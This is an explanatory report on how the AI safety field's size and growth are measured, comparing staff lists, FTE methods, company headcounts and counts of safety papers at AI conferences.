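# Where AI safety talent comes from: field growth and the share of top STEM graduates who enter

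## Who counts as an AI safety worker, and how growth is measured

AI safety is work aimed mainly at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Technical researchers and engineers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), to understand the computations inside them (interpretability) and to test what they can do (evaluation). Non-technical AI safety covers policy, governance, advocacy and similar work on the same harms. Both groups work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofits.

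The AI safety field is small, but estimates of its size vary with who is counted. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its current guide to the problem, *Loss of control*, puts the number working on "major AI risks" at a few thousand, but notes that some of them do not work on power-seeking AI, the guide's subject. A 2025 count found 1,100 people, which 80,000 Hours suspects is too low because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as AI safety. The newest figure is roughly ten times the oldest, from about four years earlier, but the increase reflects both people joining the field and a change in who is counted.

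The same ambiguity affects every question about where AI safety workers come from, including how many enter each year, what and where they studied, and how small a share of the top graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) they make up. No published source measures that share directly, so any figure for it rests on several other counts, which differ in what they include and the unit they use.

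### Narrow and broad boundaries

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), distinguishes a narrow definition of the field from a broad one. The narrow definition, the Catastrophic Conception, covers only or mainly catastrophic harm from future systems. The broad one, the Safety Conception, includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so a study of racial bias in face recognition counts alongside a study of whether a model could help a terrorist. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that researchers often state the broad definition but work by the narrow one. They would like researchers to adopt the broad one in practice too, because there is no sharp line between the two kinds of work and because the field's boundary influences which experts policymakers hear.

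*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research, gives another reason for the broad reading. Much safety work deals with practical faults in current systems, including vulnerability to inputs that attackers design to make a model fail. A definition tied to human extinction could exclude the people who do that work.

Even under the broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would exclude research on who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, on transparency as a value in itself, and on new ways for AI to help people flourish, because none of it is about reducing harm. They also reject a third definition, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and would exclude the theorists and many of the governance specialists.

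The practical argument for the narrow boundary is that a total made up mostly of fairness and reliability researchers does little to help someone judge whether enough people are working on catastrophic risk. Hilton (2023) addressed that sort of question for 80,000 Hours in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, and so left out work on other AI harms even where it might help indirectly.

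Such a count may leave out a great deal of relevant work. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that ordinary university research on robustness or transparency overlaps with the long-term safety problem, and that academia is so big that even a slight overlap matters. His model treated a unit of this adjacent work as 80% less effective than a unit of dedicated work. A commenter thought even that was too generous, arguing that alignment needs focused attention and that people pursuing other aims rarely solve its core problems. Neither offered a measurement, and a headcount can't settle the disagreement because it is about how much the adjacent work is worth.

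Counts of AI safety papers also depend on how safety is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses "a very broad definition" because no authoritative one exists. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) excludes fairness and generic robustness, and describes the field's scope as a choice of definition.

### Three workers and two units

Of three hypothetical people, the first studies interpretability at an AI company. The second is a professor who spends a fifth of the week on alignment and the rest on teaching and other research. The third is an operations manager who handles the budget, office and hiring at a safety nonprofit.

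We need a unit before we can place them. National statistical offices have long had the same difficulty with research staff, and they follow a common guide, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which defines two units. Headcount is the number of individuals who contribute. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so a person's FTE is the hours they spend on the work divided by the hours normally worked in the same period. The professor adds one to the headcount and 0.2 to the FTE total.

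The OECD asks for both totals because either one alone would mislead. Counting only people whose main job is research would understate the effort by leaving out, for example, university professors. Counting everyone who does any research would overstate it, so the manual says that people who spend less than about 0.1 FTE on research, or some 20 working days a year, should normally appear in neither total. The professor is above this threshold. No one may count for more than one FTE, however many affiliations they hold.

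Applied to AI safety, the main ways of counting treat the three people like this:

| Count | Interpretability researcher at a company | Professor, one-fifth time | Operations manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff list of safety organisations | Only if the compiler adds company safety teams | Only if the compiler adds university groups | 1 person |
| Hilton's count of direct work | 1 FTE, if the aim is to reduce existential risk | 0.2 FTE | 0, but in a separate estimate |
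| OECD rules for research staff | 1 person, 1 FTE | 1 person, 0.2 FTE | Yes, if directly serving research projects |
| Broad paper count, such as ETO's | Only through publications | Only through publications | No, unless also an author |

Interpretability falls within both the narrow and broad definitions of AI safety by topic, but whether a researcher counts also depends on the aim of the work. Hilton did not count machine learning engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but have some other main purpose. Someone who builds interpretability tools mainly to debug a commercial product could therefore be included in the broad count but not the narrow one. If the company does not publish the results, a count of papers will also miss the work.

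Professors are a problem of scale. There are far too many academics to ask each one how the week divides up, so Leech estimated an average. He started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by the share of their work relevant to long-term safety:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that also serves short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also serves the long-term problem. If, for illustration, C is 80%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is 0.9%, and 90,000 academics yield 810 FTEs. Doubling SL to 20% doubles the estimate to 1,620, even though nobody's work has changed. Leech concedes that none of the four numbers is obvious. Hilton's adaptation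 of the method gave a mean of 580 technical FTEs, compared with 196 from a database of organisations.

Counts differ most openly on operations managers. 80,000 Hours lists operations management among the ways to contribute to the field. Hilton nonetheless excluded such "complementary roles" from his total of about 400 direct workers. He estimated that there were around 800 people in these roles, so including them would have tripled the field. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 2 to 2,357. The OECD counts an accountant who works only for one research team as research staff, but not an accountant in a general office that serves many teams. By that rule, the operations manager of a small research nonprofit probably counts, but a clerk in a university payroll office does not.

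It is also unclear which students to count. Hilton excluded people who were still building skills for a safety career. The OECD manual counts doctoral students who receive pay or a grant for research, so it includes a funded doctoral student in alignment but not someone preparing alone for a job application.

### Field size, entrants and exits

Field size is the number of people or FTEs at one moment. An entrant is someone who starts a first paid job or funded research post in AI safety in a given year, and an exit is someone who stops working in the field. Labour statisticians call the former quantity a stock and the movements flows. The equation that links them appears in the OECD's *Measurement of Scientific and Technological Activities* (1995), the standard manual on counting scientific workers:

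field size next year = field size now + entrants − exits

Two counts of a field's size give only the difference between entrants and exits. A field that grows from 1,000 people to 1,200 in a year could have gained 300 and lost 100, or gained 220 and lost 20. Without separate evidence on departures, the counts establish only the minimum number of entrants, which here is 200.

A change of employer within the field is neither an entry nor an exit. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, classes such moves as internal flows. If the interpretability researcher leaves the company for a nonprofit, the nonprofit gains a hire but the number of people in the field doesn't change, so adding up every organisation's hires overstates entry. Whether a move counts as entry also depends on how broadly the field is defined. A researcher who switches from fairness to alignment enters the narrow field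 but only moves within the broad one. FTE can also grow without new entrants. If the professor goes from one day a week to three, the total rises by 0.4.

Short programmes are also easy to miscount. The OECD prefers a headcount taken on a fixed date, because the total over a whole year can count people twice. But a fellowship that takes 50 people for ten weeks in spring and another 50 in summer would have 100 participants over the year, none on 31 December, and about 19 FTEs.

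### Growth between two counts

To compare periods of different length, one converts the change into a yearly rate:

annual growth = (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

If a field grows from 200 people to 450 in three years, it has grown by a factor of 2.25. The cube root of 2.25 is about 1.31, so the field grew about 31% a year. Dividing the total rise of 125% by three would give 42%, which is too high because each year's growth builds on a larger base. At 31% a year, the field has about 262 people after one year and 343 after two, and it doubles roughly every two and a half years.

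The formula can show growth that didn't happen if the earlier count missed some organisations. Suppose a compiler lists ten organisations with 200 staff in total, then a year later discovers five more with ten staff each, all founded long before the first list. The new list has 250 people, so the formula gives 25% growth even though no organisation hired anyone that year. The compiler can correct this by adding the five organisations to the earlier count, but needs to know how many staff they had then. Using their current staff numbers may overstate the earlier count and hide real growth.

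In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its widely used estimate from 300 FTEs to 400. Hilton explained that the one-third increase reflected a better estimate, with no notable change in the number of researchers. The old figure had taken three or four hours of work and the new one about two days. His 90% range ran from 200 to 1,000, so a later count of 1,000 could reflect fivefold growth or none.

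### What a top-percentile STEM graduate is

A top-percentile graduate ranks in the top 1% of a pool of graduates on a stated measure of ability or achievement. No official measure exists. Degree marks, entrance examinations, competition medals and early publications would each identify a different 1%, and marks from different universities are hard to compare. Attendance at a famous university is a convenient but imprecise substitute. If a country's most selective universities award 5% of its STEM degrees, their graduates form a group five times too large that still excludes the best students at other universities.

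The pool of graduates also needs limits. Countries differ in what they call science, and the 1995 OECD manual treats the natural sciences, engineering, medicine and agriculture as the core, with the social sciences further out. The definition must also name a country and include a rule for foreign students, who may study in one place and work in another. Degree level changes the result most visibly. If a country awards 300,000 STEM bachelor's degrees, 100,000 master's degrees and 20,000 doctorates a year, the top 1% is 3,000, 1,000 or 200 people. If 40 of them entered AI safety, the share would be 1.3%, 4% or 20%, and any of these could be published as the share of "top STEM graduates". The entrants must also meet the same criteria as the pool. People with impressive degrees may not be in the top 1%, and many will have graduated years before they entered the field.

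### Kinds of evidence

Staff lists come closest to measuring the field's size, but they cover only the organisations the compiler finds. Counts of papers and authors include people at universities and companies that these lists miss, but only those who publish. Fellowships and courses record their applicants and participants, and sometimes where those people later work. These records are the best available evidence of entry into the field, though many entrants never go through a programme. Surveys and public career profiles can show what people studied and where, for those who respond or keep a profile. Official graduate statistics give the size of the graduate pool but contain no data on AI safety. Hiring data and interviews with employers and applicants offer evidence on why graduates do or do not enter the field, usually from small, non-random samples.

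## Counts of organisations and their staff

People usually estimate the size of the AI safety field by listing its organisations, guessing how many people at each work on safety, and adding up the guesses. Stephen McAleese has done this most thoroughly, in posts from 2022 and September 2025 on online forums that many AI safety researchers read. The second post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is the source of the figure of 1,100 people. Nobody has published a full recount since, so the best available total was 15 months old in December 2026.

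### How McAleese counted

In 2025 McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles what it finds. He then visited each organisation's website. He recorded the year each organisation began, the year it closed (if it had), the kind of work it did and its number of FTEs. He estimated the number of FTEs from the team page, LinkedIn, the organisation's publications and the people behind it, and called the result "an intuitive guess". Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, he also guessed the fraction who did. He used the starting years to work out how many organisations and FTEs there were in each year from 2010 to 2025, and fitted a curve to those totals.

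He kept separate lists for technical and non-technical work. The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40, the evaluation group METR with 31, Google DeepMind with 30 and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29. More than half of the 70 technical entries have five FTEs or fewer. The non-technical list starts with the European Commission's AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), and it includes campaign groups such as Pause AI. The FTE counts for 29 of its 45 entries are multiples of five, which suggests that many are rough estimates.

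The post exists in two versions with different figures. One gives 645 FTEs at technical organisations, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025, and the other gives 629 and 604. The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs in one version, and 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in the other. McAleese rounds the totals to 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The FTE totals differ by 2% or 3% between versions, far less than the uncertainty in many individual entries. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research fellowships, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. When a reader asked whether the larger number included volunteers, McAleese said that it was a mistake and that he would remove one row. Apart Research's *About* page now gives "100+" researchers for its fellowship over all the years it has run, so counting participants as staff could easily change this entry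 by dozens.

McAleese's 2022 count was narrower, covering researchers working to reduce existential risk from AI. For each organisation, it gave low, middle and high estimates with a note on his confidence. The list included only 20 technical organisations. To include researchers outside them, McAleese looked up the people who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and added a row of about 80 independent researchers, academics and programme participants. Readers corrected the draft heavily. One argued that the non-technical list held about 55 researchers, where McAleese had 93. He deleted two organisations that turned out to have no full-time researchers, cut his estimate for the forecasting group Epoch from ten to four, and doubled his estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI from five to ten each. His final count was about 300 technical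 and 100 non-technical researchers.

Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours, published a few months later, also came to 400. That looks like independent confirmation, but one of Hilton's three inputs was McAleese's own list, with small changes to the categories. The three inputs were:

| Input | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 | 151 |
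| Leech's method, which includes a share of academia | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's list | 267 | 81 |

Hilton combined the three numbers using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which gives about 312 technical and 107 other FTEs, or roughly 400 in total.

The AI Watch database is no longer much use for a new estimate. It records 801 positions that began in 2021, 397 in 2022 and two in 2023. Nearly three-quarters of its roughly 8,000 positions have no end date, so it is often unclear whether someone still holds the job. Hilton had already warned that the database might include people who no longer worked in the area.

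Other estimates from 2022 were rougher. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated on Twitter that there were about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. Within months he raised the estimate to 300 technical researchers, a change that had little to do with hiring. He said the first figure was off-the-cuff and missed a year of growth, and that 300 was more likely too high than too low.

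### How fast the field grew from 2022 to 2025

In the three years between McAleese's counts, technical staff grew from 300 to 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), or 26% a year. Non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, and the whole field from 400 to 1,100, or 40% a year. McAleese reports different rates, which he took from fitted curves: 21% a year for technical FTEs, 24% for technical organisations, and about 30% for both non-technical organisations and non-technical FTEs.

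One reason for the gap is that the second list is wider. Forty of the 70 technical entries in 2025 began in 2022 or earlier, but the first list had only half that many entries, although its row for independents and academics covered some of the missing staff. The non-technical list changed more, because it now included advocacy as well as research. The counts also depend on judgements about whose work is relevant. In 2022, for example, McAleese lowered his middle estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, to four or five people after readers objected. In 2025 he entered 25. A researcher who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, which would be about six people, and McAleese accepted that the entry might be too high. The centre's apparent growth of about 20 FTEs may therefore not be real.

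The other reason is that McAleese had no past headcounts for the 2025 model, so he gave each organisation its current size in every year since it began. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, has 30 technical safety FTEs in the model for 2025 and so also has 30 for 2010. Only two other organisations on the technical list existed by then, with ten FTEs each, so DeepMind accounts for 30 of the 50 FTEs in the model's first year. McAleese agreed with a reader that this was probably too many.

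Overcounting staff in 2010 makes later growth look too slow. The technical count rises from 50 FTEs in 2010 to 620 in 2025, an average of 18% a year, which is not far from the fitted 21%. If DeepMind had only one safety researcher in 2010, the starting total would be 21 and the growth rate 25%. The 30% growth rate for non-technical staff is even less reliable. McAleese found that a straight line fitted those data well, but a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling and no single rate describes it. The 30% does match the average compound rate from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025. All ten of the 2010 FTEs are governance staff at DeepMind, which was then a new start-up. If DeepMind had only one such person that year, the average would be 51%.

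In 2022 McAleese had used a different assumption, that each organisation grew in a straight line from almost nothing to its current size. Both assumptions can be applied to the 2025 list to reconstruct what the field looked like in 2022, on one consistent set of organisations:

| Basis of the 2022 figure | Technical FTEs, 2022 | Yearly growth to 2025 | Non-technical FTEs, 2022 | Yearly growth to 2025 |
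|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count at the time | 300 | 26% | 100 | 71% |
| 2025 list, every organisation always at its 2025 size | about 410 | 15% | about 290 | 18% |
| 2025 list, every organisation growing steadily from one FTE | about 160 | 57% | about 160 | 46% |

The first reconstruction assumes no hiring at existing organisations, and the second assumes that every organisation starts tiny, which is wrong for an institute that opens with a large budget. The true rate should usually lie between the two. The 26% from the two counts does for technical work, but the 71% for non-technical work is well above both reconstructions, which means that the first count left out many people whom the second would have included. A non-technical rate between 18% and 46% is more believable. For the whole field, the range is 17% to 52%, and the 40% from the raw totals is possible but on the high side.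 Including organisations that closed before 2025 and never made the list would lower all the reconstructed rates.

The clearest evidence of growth is in organisations that began in 2023 or later, which account for about 240 of the technical FTEs and 195 of the non-technical ones, together nearly two-fifths of the field. Widening the list can't explain this growth, since these organisations didn't exist to be listed earlier. However, the 435 people were not necessarily all new to AI safety. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups, leaves the technical list in 2024 and appears on the non-technical list that year as if it were new, with five FTEs doing advocacy.

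McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about a fifth below his eventual count, but the longer list could account for the whole difference. He also noted that 45 researchers described their field as "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025. That increase of almost 90% a year may overstate the field's growth, because people choose their own labels and the term became much more common over the period. When he checked the 45 against his list in 2022, he found only about eight who worked anywhere not on it.

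One reader thought the technical curves were already flattening in 2025. McAleese attributed this to counting in September, before the rest of that year's organisations had appeared. New groups also take time to set up a website and become known, so any such list will tend to undercount the last year or two.

### Who the list misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most basic objection, that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Many academics do technical safety research, some of them full time, without using the label or belonging to a group that does. Some employees of safety organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but the researcher expected the omissions to be larger. The count left out Chinese groups and gave CHAI ten FTEs, where the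 researcher would have given it 18.

McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He gave the example of someone his count would miss, a language model researcher who splits the week between testing models on ordinary benchmarks and working on new alignment methods. He considered adding a category for such people. This might make a large difference, since the input to Hilton's calculation that included a share for academia had more than twice as many technical FTEs as McAleese's list.

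Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from revisions to McAleese's figures. His 2022 model estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 model estimated more than 100 for the same year. The reader reasoned that if each new count adds people who had already been working on safety for years, the current count is probably missing people too. Based on past revisions, the reader suggested that the true total for September 2025 would be 50% to 100% higher than the count, or between 1,650 and 2,200.

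McAleese answered that he had added organisations but had also changed the model, and the change of model explains the revision for 2016. On the 2025 list, organisations that existed in 2016 have about 108 FTEs at their current sizes. Under the older assumption of steady growth from one person, the same organisations come to about 34, which is below the 2022 figure. The 2016 numbers therefore do not support a correction of 50% to 100%. The general point still holds in a weaker form, because the 2025 list included many organisations that the 2022 list had missed, especially non-technical ones. The 2025 list may have missed some too. Adding 50% to the technical total would take about 310 more FTEs, or some 60 groups of five people. One reader thought that dozens of organisations were missing, so a shortfall of that size is conceivable, but the missing people could also be concentrated in a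 few large employers.

Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* (2026) gives a much larger figure, which should be treated with caution. It estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people worked full-time in AI safety research as of 2025. An automated check on the same site in April 2026 found that the cited source referred to a few thousand people working on major AI risks, some of whom do not work on power-seeking AI. That wording matches the 80,000 Hours guide, whose estimate is looser than a count of full-time researchers.

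### Safety staff at AI companies

AI companies are the obvious large employers. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta five. One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small, and according to a separate comment, DeepMind's safety team had 40 or more people. McAleese said he had looked at each company's research agenda and output, and had counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He said his figures might be too low because the companies had been growing fast. He also saw a weakness in counting only full-time teams, since a company may have many staff who work on safety some of the time.

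A count by Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, was much higher. In her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used what she called a rough estimate to write that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 staff. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

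McAleese counts 105 people at the same four companies, including ten governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and nobody at xAI. Olson's total is three and a half times as large, and the OpenAI figure is eight times as large. The two probably counted different jobs as safety work, since six months of hiring can hardly explain the gap. Mentat points out that Olson's count doesn't define the term, and that alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, moderating users' behaviour and policy are different jobs. For example, Olson's 200 might include someone who stops a chatbot from giving out abusive content, but McAleese's 15 would not.

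Replacing McAleese's count of 105 company staff with Olson's 373 would raise the field's total from 1,100 to about 1,370, an increase of about a quarter. Olson's count is generous, so a correction of 50% or more would require many additional people in universities, governments or organisations that nobody has listed.

OpenAI also shows why a current headcount is a poor guide to earlier years. McAleese put its safety staff at ten in 2022. The following year the company set up Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, put its size at about 20. By August 2024 nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman 2024). McAleese's 2025 model uses a constant 15 people at the company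 from 2016 on, so it doesn't reflect the growth or the departures.

Published headcounts from the companies would settle some of this. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded because they thought OpenAI was too casual about safety, had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026, as Olson reported in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). In September 2026 the company proposed figures that AI developers could publish about themselves and released its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research and development that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the division of computing power between uses, but not the number of people working on safety. As AI performs more of the research, any staff count also becomes harder to interpret, because the same number of safety researchers may get through far more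 work than before, and so may their colleagues who make models more capable.

### Governments, funders and newer records

Government bodies account for a good part of the field's recent growth, according to McAleese's estimates. In September 2025 he estimated that the UK's AI Security Institute had 75 FTEs (50 technical and 25 non-technical), the European AI Office had 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had ten. These 135 FTEs make up about 12% of his total and nearly a third of the FTEs at organisations that began after 2022. He counted only the part of each body's work that he considered AI safety, so his figure for the AI Office, for example, is not comparable with its total staff.

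The same problem arises with funders. McAleese listed Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, with 15 FTEs. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026), a platform for charitable funding, reported that 119 of Coefficient Giving's 217 employees work on grants, 43 of them in teams that focus on AI. Adding a proportionate share of the staff in operations, communications and similar jobs brought Manifund's count to 75. Both counts are well above 15, though many definitions of the field would exclude grantmakers altogether.

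Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of AI safety grants that may in time make a better count possible. At launch it listed more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace*. McAleese's two lists have about 115 entries between them. This comparison overstates Trace's coverage of AI safety organisations, because its recipients include individuals and because it imported many grants for animal welfare and other causes along with the AI ones. An AI model assigns most of the cause labels, and users are warned that some may be wrong. Trace also misses safety teams that companies fund themselves, since they receive no grants, and the staff lists disagree most about these teams.

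Readers can check Trace's entries, which they can't do with an intuitive guess. At launch the developers were still planning to add details of each organisation's team, and some pages now have them. Trace's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page lists a team of 12 people, dated October 2026, and links to the organisation's own staff page. Tarbell, which pays for reporters to cover AI in newsrooms, had received about $26 million from 11 funders and does not appear on McAleese's lists. Even if it did, a staff count would miss its reporters because they work for the newsrooms. With dated team sizes for every recipient, someone could repeat the count each year and see which organisations had grown.

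Any total for the end of 2026 is, for now, an extrapolation. If the field kept growing by 17% to 52% a year, McAleese's count of 1,100 FTEs would have risen to about 1,300 to 1,850 by December 2026. This range uses his definition and has the same omissions as his count.

### Comparison with capabilities staff

One reader of the 2025 count soon argued that the number of people working to make AI systems more capable was growing faster, at perhaps 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for technical safety. As evidence, the reader said that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the yearly number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years.

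The arithmetic is correct. Doubling every two years is 41% growth a year, and tripling in four years is 32%. OpenAI's staff grew much faster, at 78% a year over four years. But the company figures cover all staff, including salespeople, lawyers and the safety teams themselves, and the fastest-growing companies don't represent AI research as a whole. For safety, the 21% is a fitted rate, lowered by a 2010 figure for DeepMind that is too large. The two technical counts give 26%, and the reconstructed range of 15% to 57% extends both below and above the 30% to 40% claimed for capabilities. It is therefore unclear from these data which group grew faster between 2022 and 2025.

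The question is easier to answer within a single company, because at least the definitions stay the same. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Olson's figure of 200 safety staff would be 4.4% of the 4,500. To keep that share at 8,000, OpenAI would need about 355 safety staff. It would have to add about 155 in nine months, which is more than McAleese found at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI combined. If it added none, the share would fall to 2.5%.

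There is less doubt that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, though the ratio again depends on who is counted. Todd said in 2022 that more than 100,000 people were working on AI capabilities. McAleese thought the number was much lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition of AI development jobs, which covers those that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to building, training or deploying AI systems. It found about 1.6 million advertisements for such jobs in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026. The number of advertisements is not the number of workers, and many of these jobs involve adapting existing methods to an employer's needs. There was about one technical safety researcher for every 330 capabilities workers in 2022, based on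 Todd's figure and a count of 300 safety researchers, but the ratio would be closer to one to ten if only a few thousand people at the frontier were counted.

Neither ratio shows how many safety researchers would be enough. One reader of Hilton's estimate asked whether 80,000 Hours would like the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in October 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed the minimum, judging by the resources that went into comparable problems in the past. He had used ChatGPT with web search to estimate the size of those earlier projects, and he conceded that the answer depends heavily on the comparison chosen, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one, Newton. Another reader objected that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. By McAleese's standard, his count of 1,100 is well short of enough, while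 the few thousand people in the 80,000 Hours guide might already be enough.

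## Counts of research papers and authors

Counting published papers can capture the university researchers whom McAleese's staff lists leave out. The number of AI safety papers at the main AI conferences has roughly doubled each year since 2020, while technical staff at safety organisations grew by about a quarter a year. Much of the difference in growth comes from researchers outside those organisations, and some comes from how people decide what counts as a safety paper.

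### Safety papers at ten conferences

AI researchers publish many of their main results at peer-reviewed conferences. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the papers, three on language processing 21.1%, and three on ethics and society 2.5%. The collection leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. They built it to examine how AI research treats racial harm, and they argue that AI safety cannot protect everyone while it ignores anti-Blackness.

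They put each paper in one of four classes according to its main focus. Safety covers work on giving very capable systems the right goals, explaining how they work inside, or stopping them from escaping human control or helping someone cause a catastrophe, for example with weapons of mass destruction. Ethics covers research on discrimination, privacy and similar harms to people. Reliability covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrower or already deployed models, and the rest is general machine learning.

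Silva and Oduro used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to screen the titles and abstracts, and it picked out 3,172 papers as possible safety research. They used a second DeepSeek model to classify safety as each paper's primary goal, one of several equal goals or a side note. Dropping the papers where safety was a side note left 2,182. There were 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers concern interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

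To test these labels, Silva and Oduro ran a sample of papers through Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, and on 85% about whether the topic was more than a side note. Most papers pass the second test, so even careless judges would often agree on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.89 for the first decision and only 0.46 for the second. A different measure, better suited to lopsided categories, gave 0.79 for the second.

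One of the two researchers then read the titles and abstracts of the papers on which the models disagreed. She sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 disputes about side notes but only 12 of 30 about the first screening. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept a paper that did not belong, as Silva and Oduro had intended when they told it to keep doubtful cases. These checks can't detect papers that both models got wrong.

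### How fast the number of papers grew

Between 2020 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew by a factor of almost 38, which is 107% a year:

(1,282 ÷ 34)^(1 ÷ 5) − 1 = 107%

The number of safety papers grew partly because the conferences did. They accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, an increase of 24% a year. Safety's share of those papers grew by 67% a year, so the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 1.24 × 1.67, or 2.07, each year. If safety had kept its 2020 share, the conferences would have published about 99 safety papers in 2025.

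*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, gives similar results for three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its figures also extend into 2026:

| Year | Safety papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not covered | 9 (0.3%) |
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2021 | 126 in 2021 and 2022 together | 31 (0.7%) |
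| 2022 | see 2021 | 48 (1.0%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | not covered | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

Growth at the three conferences was 96% a year from 2020 to 2025. The two counts both cover these conferences and rely on DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the classes are right.

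The number of safety papers more than doubled again in 2026. ICLR and ICML accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025. If 6.1% of those were about safety, the same share as at the three conferences together, the two published roughly 430 safety papers that year, compared with 999 in 2026. This time, more of the growth came from the two conferences accepting 70% more papers than from the increase in safety's share, which rose by about 37%.

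The 107% growth rate is sensitive to the decision about side notes, where agreement between the two models was lowest. Silva and Oduro point out that the 3,172 papers from the first screening follow the same upward trend as the 2,182 they confirmed, with a roughly constant gap. The gap averages 1.4 percentage points of all accepted papers, which is small compared with the 6.4% share in 2025 but nearly three times the 0.5% share in 2020. Adding it to both years gives about 133 papers in 2020 and 1,570 in 2025, or growth of 64% a year. The field's published output clearly grew fast, but the rate is imprecise because it starts from only 34 papers.

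### Broader definitions

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers but not the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

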